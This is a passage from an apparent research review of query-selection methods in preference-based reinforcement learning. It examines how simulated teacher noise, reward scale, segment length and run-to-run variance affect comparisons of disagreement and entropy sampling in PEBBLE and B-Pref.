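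It is still a hypothesis that Stoc hurts single-predictor entropy sampling more than disagreement sampling, and that Mistake affects both equally. B-Pref's written findings don't settle it. Neither do Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, which used Bradley-Terry labels, about 5% to 15% of them wrong, and had no error-free teacher for comparison.

The units of the reward function also affect Stoc's labels, because B-Pref's Stoc teacher uses the Bradley-Terry formula without adjusting for the scale of the true reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, but the gap of 0.2 would become 2, and Stoc would label the pair correctly 88% of the time instead of 55%. Near-ties could therefore be a serious problem on one task and a minor one on another just because the designers chose different units. Zhou and Biyik reduce this problem by normalising the returns before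 generating labels.

The agent's progress has a similar effect. When a robot can't yet stand up, most of its clips may receive almost no reward, so the true reward gaps between them are small and Stoc answers many queries nearly at random. A harder task could keep the agent in this phase longer and waste more of the query budget, regardless of the score used to choose queries.

Two papers can also use the same name for different teachers. The Skip teacher that Metcalf and colleagues describe, unlike B-Pref's, discards 10% of the queries at random, which should affect all sampling methods equally. Their Oracle, also unlike B-Pref's, reports a tie when two returns are identical. If a score works better with "Skip" in one paper than in another, the teacher's rules may be the reason.

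Human teachers may judge near-ties by a different standard than they use for clearer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to prefer the Hopper clip in which the robot moved further right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker if the clips were roughly equal. A sampling method that selected mostly close calls would then collect many answers about height and few about forward movement. For the pendulum, they also warned contractors to expect "a lot of ties" in which it had already fallen. How often people report ties, and what standard they use for close calls, therefore depends on the task.

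### Reward scale and segment length

Reward scale and segment length affect how often disagreement and entropy choose different pairs, because both change the gap between the two segments' predicted returns. As that gap grows, disagreement behaves more like the entropy of the mean prediction, but not like the entropy of a single predictor.

Segment length often varies from task to task within one study. PEBBLE's segments are five times as long for its walking and running robots as for its robot arms, and Christiano and colleagues' robot clips range from 15 to 60 steps. If two tasks have the same average difference in predicted reward per step, the gap in total predicted reward is four times as large with 60 steps as with 15. A score may therefore depend mainly on how the members' votes split in a task with long segments, and on the exact size of their predicted gaps in a task with short ones.

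Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned Quadruped better from longer segments than from single steps, and they suggest that longer segments give the reward model more context. The limit on predicted rewards may also have contributed. The predicted rewards of two single steps can differ by at most 2, so the preference predictor can never give a probability above 0.88 and can't fully fit a teacher who always picks the better step.

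This experiment doesn't show whether segment length changes the ranking of disagreement and entropy. Finding out would require testing both scores at each length and specifying which version of entropy was used. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the test would also have to account for the effect of length itself.

A check that takes less compute is to score the same candidate pool with both criteria and count the pairs that both select. If the two selections overlap by 90% throughout training, only about 140 of 1,400 queries differ, so a large difference in returns would be hard to attribute to the queries. If the overlap is close to that of two random selections, the choice of criterion could explain much more of the difference. PEBBLE and B-Pref do not report this overlap.

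### Could the differences be due to chance?

The measured order of two sampling methods can change from task to task even if one is slightly better on all of them. Suppose one score truly improves normalised return by 0.05 on each of four tasks, and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. That is about the spread for PEBBLE on Quadruped with the Oracle teacher in the 2024 results.

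| Runs per method | Chance of the wrong order on one task | Chance of the wrong order on at least one of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 81% |
| 5 | 30% | 76% |
| 10 | 23% | 64% |
| 50 | 5% | 18% |

With ten runs, as in PEBBLE and B-Pref, a mixed result on four tasks would be more likely than a consistent one, so near-ties, segment length or ensemble quality would not be needed to explain a mixed result.

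We don't have a table of returns from PEBBLE or B-Pref, so we can't calculate whether the actual differences between disagreement and entropy exceed this variation. B-Pref concludes that the effects of design decisions vary with the task setup, but it tested sampling methods on only one robot, so it can't show that the methods' ranking changes between tasks.

It is also harder to show that a gain differs between two tasks than to show that it exists on one. A clear gain on Quadruped and no clear gain on Cheetah could both come from the same true effect, so the right test compares the two gains with each other. With ten runs per method and the 2024 spreads of 0.15 for Quadruped and 0.18 for Cheetah, the standard error of the difference between the gains is

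$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.15)^2}{10} + \frac{2(0.18)^2}{10}} \approx 0.10.$$

The gain on Quadruped would have to exceed the gain on Cheetah by about 0.21 to be two standard errors larger. (The 2024 experiments used different query budgets on the two robots, so this is only a rough guide to PEBBLE.)

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences between disagreement and uniform sampling in Yang and colleagues' robot-arm experiment. If their ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, disagreement did better than uniform sampling by more than two standard errors on Door Close and Reach, and worse by more than two on Button Press Wall, Faucet Close and Sweep. If the two methods were equally good, chance would usually produce no difference that large in seven tasks.

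Some of those spreads are very small, however. On Door Close, the five runs with uniform sampling varied by only 0.1 points around 72.3. If all five runs used the same ten queries, the spread would not include the variation that comes from drawing different queries. A fair test of a selection method needs a new set of queries in every run.

Measuring the reward model directly can make a difference easier to detect. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, the ensemble's gain of 0.12 in log-likelihood was nearly five times the standard deviation between runs, so 12 runs were more than enough. Their result is an average over 12 tasks, which reduces the noise but hides any variation in the gain between tasks. A comparison of disagreement and entropy could report log-likelihood for each task, alongside the policy's true return.
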